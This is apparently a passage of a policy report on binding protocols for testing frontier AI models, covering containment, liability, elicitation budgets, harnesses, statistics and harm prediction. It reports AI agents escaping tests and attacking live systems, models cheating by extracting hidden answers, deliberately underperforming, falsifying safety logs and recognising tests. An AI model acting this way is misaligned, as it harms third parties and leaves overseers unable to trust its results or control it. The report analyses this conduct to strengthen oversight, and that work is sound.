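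A scoring system should not let skill make up for a lack of independence. An evaluator that scores 9 out of 10 for skill and 2 for independence averages 5.5, the same as one that scores 5.5 on both. The first could be a highly skilled laboratory that the developer half owns, and a minimum score on each criterion would exclude it.

Credentials are also only indirect evidence of ability. The regulator could test ability more directly by giving each candidate an older model whose dangerous abilities other teams have already measured. An evaluator who finds that the model succeeds at 3% of hacking tasks, when three other teams got about 20%, probably isn't good enough at eliciting a model's abilities. American medical laboratories take a similar test, analysing samples whose contents the organisers already know.

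The AI Office's scores would not apply to the European Commission's scientific panel or to experts the Commission may appoint itself. The Commission's invitation to the workshop excluded the requirements for both. The appointed experts must still meet the AI Act's general requirements on expertise and independence. But a developer whose own evaluator has to reach a published score could reasonably ask why the Commission's expert does not. The Commission could avoid this objection by publishing its appointees' scores on the same scale.

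Even good evaluators can be short of time and staff. During their visit to OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A regulator that orders an evaluation must therefore check that the team is both skilled enough and large enough for the job.

### Keeping secrets

Before appointing an expert, the European Commission must assess whether the expert has adequate security procedures or access to them. The expert must maintain those procedures throughout the appointment, and the Commission can end the appointment if they fail. The regulation also applies the professional secrecy rule in Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which still binds people after their work ends. Under Article 78(2) of the AI Act, evaluators must ask only for strictly necessary data, protect it against intruders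 and delete it once they no longer need it.

The FRONTIER Act gives the developer more control. The developer could impose its own security rules on a verifier, as long as they are reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential information. For the yearly audit, it could restrict note-taking and copying, or make auditors read documents on its premises. Such rules can protect a secret training method, but they can also slow an evaluator down. The bill sensibly requires verifiers to describe in their report any material limit on their access, so that a reader can see, for instance, that the developer kept a verifier away from its monitoring system.

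Secrecy can also hide mistakes. Reports that go to the Under Secretary would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, although the developer would have to publish a redacted copy. Government officials, but not the public, could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seems too broad. This excludes outside researchers, who often have the best chance of noticing a flawed method.

European evaluators must delete data once it has served its purpose, while American verifiers and developers would have to keep the full report and its supporting material for at least five years. Early deletion reduces what a thief could steal, but the developer may need the test transcripts to dispute the result. A protocol could require the evaluator to keep the transcripts until any challenge has ended and to delete model weights and passwords as soon as testing stops. It should also require the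 evaluator to report a suspected leak to the developer within a day, so the developer can close accounts before anyone uses them.

### Keeping the model inside the test

Evaluators must protect people who have no part in a test, because a model that can use a computer and reach the internet may act outside the laboratory. Several incidents in 2026 made this duty urgent.

Some incidents happened during developers' own tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Charnock and colleagues cite disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI about agents that evaded oversight, escaped their test environments or reached outside systems. Models also breached outside systems in tests run by Irregular, a private security contractor.

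Government testers had similar trouble. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one cyber evaluation 122 times on seven frontier models. In 10 of those runs, agents acted against real targets on the live internet, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, though some actions had a limited effect outside the test. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but discovered it on 28 July, three days after the runs began.

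Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. An evaluator who made 500 attempts at the simulated hospital network, with the same models and conditions, could expect about 41 runs with unsanctioned actions. The real number could be much lower or higher, because nearly all the unsanctioned actions in the British test came from one model.

The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do. Evaluators can avoid the risk of attacking third parties by cutting off internet access, but they may then underestimate a model.

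Evaluators need technical limits that work whatever the model believes about its surroundings, because telling it to stay within the test is not enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the British evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

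The institute is adding real-time monitoring and more precise network controls to its future evaluations, and it has scanned about 40,000 old transcripts. A binding protocol could turn measures like these into duties:

- Evaluators run tests in a sealed network by default, with copies of the tools and websites that the model is likely to need.
- If a test needs the live internet, a senior official approves it in writing, and the evaluator limits the connection to named addresses.
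- A person watches every live run and can stop it at once.
- The evaluator begins with a few short runs and checks the transcripts before starting hundreds.
- If the model gets out, the evaluator tells the people affected, the developer and the regulator within 24 hours.

These rules would make testing slower and more expensive. The evaluator could keep the cost down by running most attempts in the sealed network and only a few with live access, then comparing the success rates. If the rates are close, the sealed network is good enough for later tests of similar models.

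The EU regulation's chapter on evaluations contains no such rules. The Commission can have a developer's logging switched off, which may even make an escape harder to notice, so its own staff should watch the test whenever it uses that power.

### Who is liable for the damage?

Suppose a regulator orders an evaluation, an agent escapes, and a small company that has never heard of the test loses €2 million while its servers are down. The company could try to recover the loss from the regulator, the evaluator or the developer, and might fail against all three.

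Under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Union must pay for damage its institutions or staff cause in their work. The courts require a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals. A company would struggle to prove such a breach while no written containment rule exists. It is also unclear how far the Commission would have to pay for the mistakes of an outside expert.

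In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for the negligence of its employees, but it excludes independent contractors and claims that arise abroad. An AI agent with internet access could easily damage a server in another country. The Act also exempts discretionary decisions, and an agency would probably argue that the design of a test is one.

*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) shows how a binding protocol could weaken that argument. A baby caught polio from a vaccine, and his family claimed that federal officials had licensed it without first getting test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the case continue because an official has no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. If a protocol required evaluators to use a sealed network and a government team left the connection open, a victim could likewise argue that the team had no discretion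 to do so. Agencies may resist detailed containment rules because the rules would expose them to such lawsuits, but that exposure is also a good reason to have the rules.

The FRONTIER Act would, oddly, shield private verifiers from liability for some catastrophic harms but not for smaller ones. If a catastrophic risk comes true in a model they assessed, they are immune from claims, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. Without some protection, firms might be unable to get insurance and so stay out of the market. The bill defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A verifier whose test caused $2 million in damage would be liable under ordinary law, but if the test caused $2 billion in damage and a court treated that as a catastrophic risk of the model, nobody could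 sue the verifier for the money, even if it had been grossly careless.

The developer will often be the richest party to sue. Making it pay would be unfair if the regulator demanded a version of the model without safeguards and the evaluator then failed to contain it, but fair if the developer had seen the model escape before and did not warn anyone.

A better rule would have the regulator compensate the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The regulator has the records to work out which of three organisations left a connection open, so the victim would not need to. Taxpayers might object to covering damage caused by a private company's model, so developers could pay into a compensation fund, just as they could pay for the evaluations. Licensed verifiers could be required to carry insurance, and an insurer would probably want to inspect the test network before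 covering them.

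## Running and scoring tests on a learned model

Once evaluators have a sealed copy of the hospital network and the access they need, they have to choose which copy of the model to test, how long it can work on each attempt, what software it runs in, how many attempts it gets and what counts as a takeover. Any of these choices can change whether the model stays within the limit of one takeover in ten attempts, so the protocol has to settle them before anyone sees a result.

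### Freezing the checkpoint

During training, a developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints with the same product name can differ a good deal in ability. After its first tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) received a newer checkpoint that was better at attacking simulated networks, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

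Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that some people thought Mythos Preview was hardly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they had seen results from an early internal checkpoint. The "April" version, which Anthropic gave to participants in its Project Glasswing, was much stronger.

The protocol should name one checkpoint, identify it by the hash of its weights, and forbid the developer from changing it until any dispute has ended. The freeze should also cover the system prompt, the filters and the settings that control how random the model's answers are. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators need access to the same model even after the developer has replaced it. Without this access, nobody else could repeat the runs, and the developer could more easily publish only the ones it liked.

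### Why a failed attempt does not prove inability

A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. AISI's simulated network Cooling Tower is meant to measure how well a model can attack industrial control systems. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint could not complete it, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts.

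Sometimes the test itself is faulty. El Filali and Bedar describe tasks whose instructions leave out a file path that the grading program later uses. An evaluator can catch many such faults by first running a known correct solution through the test.

Token budgets are harder to set well. Evaluators usually cap the tokens a model can use in each attempt, to save money and keep results comparable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security firm Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

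AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. At that rate, each doubling of tokens adds a little over 5 percentage points, and the model would cross a 10% limit at about 4 million tokens. A regulator that tested it with 2 million would pass it.

Small token budgets are useful for tracking progress from one model to the next. AISI caps these tests at 2.5 million tokens per task because recent models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate the trend. It acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do, so a result from such a test is a poor basis for clearing a model.

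### How a protocol can state the effort required

The EU Code's "state-of-the-art" standard for elicitation is too loose to support a numerical limit. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the kinds of measure it covers, which include extra computing during the test, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. A protocol could turn these into minimum requirements:

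- The evaluators try several prompts and sets of tools on practice tasks, then use the best combination in the real test.
- They keep doubling the token budget until a doubling adds less than two percentage points, or until they reach a ceiling that the protocol sets.
- If the developer has run the same tasks, the evaluators must at least match its score or explain why they could not.
- They record how many staff hours and how much money they spent.

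The token ceiling is the hardest figure to choose. Irregular suggests looking at cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise once extra tokens only prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget that minimizes this cost is sensible for routine work but less suitable for testing a dangerous ability, because a foreign intelligence service might pay ten times as much for each success.

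A large token budget is affordable, at least for single tasks. With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. But all of this evidence comes from hacking tasks, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest a larger budget may not help with all software tasks. The same budget may not suit a biology test.

### Choosing the harness

The harness is the software around the model, and it controls how much the model can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the model must work out for itself. ARC Prize's "Standard" harness let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and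 condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the best scores under each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
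| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored far higher with no reasoning effort under the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort under the Standard harness. An evaluator who chose low effort and the Standard harness would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score almost 100%.

ARC Prize now reports both results because the Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Many reports mistakenly mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage did the same.

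Attackers will use whatever works best, so a regulator testing for dangerous abilities should act on the highest score from any harness listed in the protocol. To compare companies, it can also run the same harness on every company's models. The listed harnesses can include general tools but not hints about the particular task, because with hints the evaluators would partly be measuring their own skill at hacking.

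Developers know a lot about which settings suit their models, but they won't always volunteer that information. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of long games. When OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had good reason to object to a low score on this benchmark, but a developer would not have the same reason on a test for dangerous abilities, so the protocol should require developers to disclose the settings they use in their products and internal tests.

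### What counts as a success

GPT-5.6 Sol also caused trouble for METR, this time over scoring. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different estimates depending on what it did with these attempts:

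| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Too high to measure reliably |

Leaving out the disputed attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so it was not a neutral choice. METR had few long tasks to begin with, as only five of the 228 tasks in its collection are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

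METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on the general trend in AI, and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was a reasonable judgement for a voluntary evaluation, but in a binding one the outcome would depend partly on figures from the company under test.

How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. If a model breaks into the scoring program instead of the target hospital network, it has shown that it can break into computer systems, and scoring the attempt as an ordinary failure would hide that. Stealing the answers to a biology test, however, shows nothing about the model's ability in biology. The evaluators could close the loophole, repeat the attempt and report both results. If they can't close it, they should probably count the exploit as a success in a hacking test. Whoever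 classifies these attempts should not know how close the model is to the limit.

The protocol must also specify how to score partial successes. AISI's other simulated network, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished, so a pass-or-fail test would give it the same score as a model that failed at the first step. A regulator could keep full takeover as its legal limit and use the number of steps completed as an early warning.

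### How many attempts are enough

The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to support a claim as precise as a doubling of the model's ability.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, a common choice for small samples, includes every true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate *r*. For *n* attempts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Solving for *p*, with *z* = 1.96, gives these limits:

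(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10, this comes to 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11 to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31 to 83%. The two ranges overlap a great deal. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The scores on The Last Ones alone would not prove that the newer checkpoint is better, but AISI has other evidence, because that checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower.

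With a small sample, a single result can also change whether evaluators are confident that a model is over a limit. With 3 successes in 10, the lower end of the interval is just above a one-in-ten limit. With 2 in 10, the interval runs from about 6 to 51%, so the evaluators could no longer be confident that the model was over the limit.

Now suppose the law sets a stricter limit of 5%, and the developer has to show that its model's success rate is below it. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts would be 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%. It is 5.1% after 58 attempts and 4.8% after 59, so the developer needs 59 attempts without a success. The same calculation gives 29 attempts for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit.

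This test often fails models that are fairly safe. A model with a true rate of 3% is well under the limit, but it would have no successes in 59 attempts only about 17% of the time (0.97⁵⁹ ≈ 0.17). The developer can improve the chance of passing by running a longer test that allows a few successes. A model with a true rate of 5% would pass any given test in the table no more than about one time in twenty.

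| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 17% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 23% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% | 37% |
| About 630 | 22 | Almost 100% | 80% |

At $10 an attempt, the longest of these tests would cost about $6,300 for one task and $252,000 for forty. These calculations also assume that the attempts are independent and that the harness works. If a broken tool makes every attempt fail, 630 attempts give no more evidence about the model than one. A low success rate on one simulated hospital network does not show that the model would fail on another, so evaluators should spread their attempts over several networks.

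### Who should bear the errors

A test can fail a model that is under the limit or pass one that is over it. The developer bears the consequences of the first mistake, through a delayed launch or extra protections, and the public bears those of the second.

The burden of proof largely determines which mistake is more common. If the regulator had to prove with the same 95% confidence that a model was above the 5% limit, it would need at least 7 successes in 59 attempts. A model with a true rate of 10%, twice the limit, would then pass the test about 62% of the time.

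For the most severe harms, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids, the developer should have to prove that its model is under the limit. A developer that thinks a short test is unfair can pay for more attempts, while a hospital patient has no comparable way to reduce the risk. The case for this requirement is weaker for less serious harms, because a delay might be worse than the harm itself. The regulator could accept lower confidence for those.

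Whichever rule applies, the developer has to choose the length of the test before it starts. If the developer could run the 59-attempt test three times and keep the best result, a model exactly at the limit would have about a 14% chance of passing, almost three times as high as intended.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model, unlike a car in a crash test, may well be able to tell that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, matters because the model may then behave differently than it would with real users.

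*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether it came from an evaluation. It scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model outscored its older ones.

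The measurement has its own problems. Questions that worked well with one model could work badly with another. The results also depended on which company's model had produced the real conversations, since those from Claude models looked more natural to every model. The researchers also had to assume that models answer honestly. Above all, they asked the models directly, which shows whether a model can recognise a test but not whether it thinks about being tested without being asked, or acts on that suspicion.

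Evidence on unprompted awareness comes from what models write while they reason. A March 2026 OpenAI post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked back at the training of the company's o3 model. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The share of samples from these tests in which o3 mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training meant only to improve its abilities, before any safety training. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero, although the model did reason more about how someone might grade or monitor it.

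A model's awareness that it is being tested can make it look safer than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when this awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. But the evidence is mixed. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). These findings may be compatible, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

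For the same reason, it is not necessarily good news when a model mentions being tested less often. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model might think about tests less often, or just write about them less. OpenAI had this problem with a test in which o3 could falsify safety logs. By release, both the misbehaviour and the reasoning about oversight had almost disappeared, but OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped voicing such thoughts.

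METR took some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating, reasoning that OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This judgement may be scientifically sound, but a regulator could not easily turn it into a pass mark.

A protocol can require evaluators to measure whether a model can detect that it is being tested, even though it can't prevent this. Li and colleagues recommend publishing an awareness score next to each safety result, so that readers know how recognisable the test was. Developers should also disclose whether they trained the model to change its written reasoning, because such training could teach it to hide its intentions. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators who study deception also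 need to examine the model's internals. In one experiment, researchers adjusted a model's internal calculations and got it to behave during a test as it did with real users.

Sometimes a test won't produce a result that evaluators can trust. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The protocol needs to allow an "inconclusive" result, or evaluators will feel pressure to report a clean score they don't believe.

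### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a capability test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A legal limit could encourage this. In one experiment, OpenAI told o3 that a score above a certain level would block its release. The model underperformed deliberately in 1.7% of samples late in its capabilities training and in 10.8% by the time of release. Evaluators should therefore not mention the limit in the task, although the model's training data may have described the law. They could also run the same questions after telling the model that a low score would block release, and compare the results.

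A model that hides its abilities well is very difficult to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to find those two. After 160 hours, it had classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, which is still worse than guessing.

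When the researchers trained each sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question, its full ability returned. Training on other kinds of task did not have this effect. The method failed as a lie detector only because some of the harmless models improved too.

A regulator enforcing a capability limit mostly needs to know what a model can do. The protocol could therefore require evaluators to train a copy of the model on a successful attack from a practice network, test the copy on the hidden networks, and use the higher of the original's and the copy's scores. Nobody would have to prove that the model or its developer had deliberately kept the original score low, but the developer would have to provide fine-tuning access.

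This may not work as well in practice. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a built-in password may be easier to unlock than models that hold back on their own. They also used only one underlying model and questions with clear right answers. Taking over a hospital network is a much longer task, and a single example may not be enough.

### Testing the safeguards

A safeguard evaluation can go wrong in different ways from a capability evaluation, and evaluators have to repeat it for different reasons.

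| | Capability evaluation | Safeguard evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Without refusals or filters | The finished product, with all its protections |
| A success | The model completes the dangerous task | A tester gets dangerous help despite the protections |
| Common reason for a falsely low result | Small budget or weak harness | Too few skilled attackers |
| When to repeat it | Better tools or elicitation methods appear | Someone discovers a new way around the protections |

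A low average attack success rate is less reassuring for safeguards. A filter that stops 99.9% of dangerous requests still lets through a thousand in every million. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random, and once one finds a wording that works, thousands of others can copy it. Evaluators should therefore report the success rate, how long skilled testers needed to get past the protections, and whether others could easily repeat the method.

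Evaluating the product cannot replace evaluating the unprotected model, or vice versa. If the product refuses every request to attack a hospital, the evaluators have learned little about what would happen if someone stole the weights. The product may also be safe enough to release even if the unprotected model can carry out the attack. METR received both kinds of version for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The signed report

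The final report has to state the conditions along with the score. In the hospital example, it might state that the frozen checkpoint, without refusals or filters and with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, took over the network in 7 of 100 attempts. That measured rate is below the one-in-ten limit, but the 95% interval is about 3 to 14%, so the true rate could be above it. The report should also account for every planned attempt, including those that crashed, and explain any departure from the protocol.

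OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before it was published. METR says the teams were checking for confidential information and that their review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A binding protocol could give the developer five working days to mark trade secrets and attach its own comments, but no power to change or delay the findings.

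## Predicting harm from test results, and disputing the prediction

When a signed report records that a model took over the simulated hospital network in 7 of 100 attempts, another team with the same checkpoint and harness can check the result by repeating the test. But a regulator that wants to delay a release or demand extra protections usually also needs to predict that people would come to harm if the developer went ahead. Repeating the test cannot confirm that prediction, because it depends on real hospitals, real criminals and how well the product's filters work. A developer could therefore accept every figure in the report and still dispute the prediction.

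A binding protocol should separate the test result from the prediction of harm. The evaluator would sign the result, while the regulator would write the prediction and be accountable for it. An evaluator who is an expert in network security can tell a real takeover from a fault in the scoring program, but has no special knowledge of how many criminal gangs want to attack hospitals.

### From test success to harm

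For a model that people might misuse, the prediction has five links, and each needs its own evidence.

| Link | What has to be true | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Test success | The model completed the task under the protocol's conditions | Transcripts, the number of attempts and the confidence interval |
| Real-world capability | It can do the same outside the test | Tests on several networks with defenders at work; trials in which people use the model in a real laboratory |
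| An actor who would use it | Someone has the motive, money and materials, and gains something they could not easily get elsewhere | Intelligence and police records; comparison with people who have only the internet or older models |
| Safeguards that fail | That person gets past the refusals, filters and account bans, or steals the weights | Safeguard evaluations, security audits and misuse reports from earlier models |
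| Harm | The attack hurts people before anyone stops it | Records of past attacks, emergency exercises and models of how a disease spreads |

If a model attacks someone without being told to, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, harm doesn't require a human actor, and the safeguards that matter are the ones that contain the model.

Putting a figure on each link shows which disagreements matter. Suppose a regulator estimates that criminal gangs would use a new model to try to take over hospital networks 400 times a year. The product's filters stop 95% of these attempts, which leaves 20. The model succeeded in 15% of test attempts, but real hospitals have staff who watch for intruders, so the regulator assumes a success rate of 5%. It predicts one takeover a year (400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1).

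If the developer can show that its filters stop 99% of attempts, the prediction falls to one takeover every five years. If hospital staff turn out to be no help, it rises to three a year. The developer could also argue that the gangs would have managed some of these attacks without the model, in which case only the increase should count against the release.

Multiplying the probabilities of the links can understate the risk, because the links affect one another. The gangs that get past a filter are probably more skilled, so they would also do better than average against the hospital.

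### What a laboratory trial found

In biology, there can be a wide gap between test success and real-world capability. Frontier models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, but growing a virus also takes manual skill and practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help people with almost no laboratory experience.

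For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 such people worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

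The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person is far too small to show that AI helped or hindered.

The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. But the AI group did less well than one might expect from the models' test scores. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

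So few people finished the core tasks that the main comparison had little statistical power. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so they later added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. In that analysis, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a drop of about a quarter) to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 85%.

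By December 2026, even the newest model the participants used was about sixteen months old. They started with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and got GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

### Why developers take precautions anyway

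Anthropic had already added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month before the trial began. It said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, though it did not claim to have shown that it would.

A critic of such precautions can point out that the trial is much closer to real life than any written test, and that the models did not help more people finish even without their safety classifiers. The interval also makes a very large benefit unlikely, at least for novices using those models. The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or set anything up. Filters that block dangerous questions also block some legitimate ones, and a biologist working on a vaccine may lose hours to them.

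Supporters of precaution can reply that a trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling is weak evidence that there was no doubling. The participants were mostly undergraduates who had four hours of AI training and could work on the tasks only during sessions. A determined group could take longer, recruit someone with experience and use a newer model. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which might matter more to people who can keep trying. If a disease does spread, nobody can undo the model release that made it possible.

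The supporters have the better argument about filters, which cost fairly little and can be loosened later by the developer. The trial is a much bigger problem for a regulator that wants to base a claim about weapons only on a high score on a written biology test. That regulator should at least explain why the new model would help people in a laboratory more than the 2025 models did.

Regulators cannot order an eight-week trial for every release, and this one took another six months to be published. They could fund a similar trial each year using the best models available at the time, and compare the results with the same models' scores on written tests. This would give them at least a rough idea of how much a higher score matters in practice.

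### When a warning is probably wrong

Even an accurate test can give mostly false warnings if dangerous models are rare. Suppose a regulator has a warning test with 90% sensitivity, which means that it flags 90% of dangerous models, and 90% specificity, which means that it clears 90% of the others. Suppose also that 5% of models are dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, the test would give these results:

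| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No warning | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 warnings are correct, or about 32%. For a sensitivity *s*, a specificity *c* and a share *b* of dangerous models (the base rate), the chance that a warning is correct is:

*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*))

When a model triggers the warning, its developer can fairly say that the warning is probably a false alarm, and the regulator can fairly reply that the chance of danger has risen from 5% to 32%. If every warning led to a delay, there would be about two needless delays for each useful one. That could be justified if the danger is an epidemic, but not if it is a wave of spam.

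The share of warnings that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. If 20% of models are dangerous, 69% of warnings are correct, but if only 1% are dangerous, that share falls to 8%. A second test with the same accuracy would help a lot. Of the 140 flagged models, it would flag about 40 of the dangerous ones and 10 of the others, so about 81% of the models flagged by both tests would be dangerous. But this works only if the two tests go wrong for different reasons. If both use the same unrealistic hospital network, the second will mostly repeat the first's mistakes.

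A developer can't check any of this from the warning alone. The regulator should disclose:

- what it counts as dangerous, and over what period
- its estimate of the base rate, and where that comes from
- the models it used to measure sensitivity and specificity, how many there were, and how it knew which were dangerous
- every earlier warning, including those that turned out to be wrong
- a range for the final figure, along with the assumption that affects it most

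Few models are available for measuring a test's accuracy, so the estimates are imprecise. Suppose the regulator measured the 90% specificity on 20 harmless models, of which the test cleared 18. The 95% confidence interval for the true specificity is about 70% to 97%. With the other figures unchanged, between about 14% and 61% of warnings could be correct.

Models that everyone agrees are dangerous are also hard to find. Evaluators may have to make some, for instance by training a model in a sealed laboratory on successful attacks. They would then know what the model can do, but not whether anyone would have used it to cause harm.

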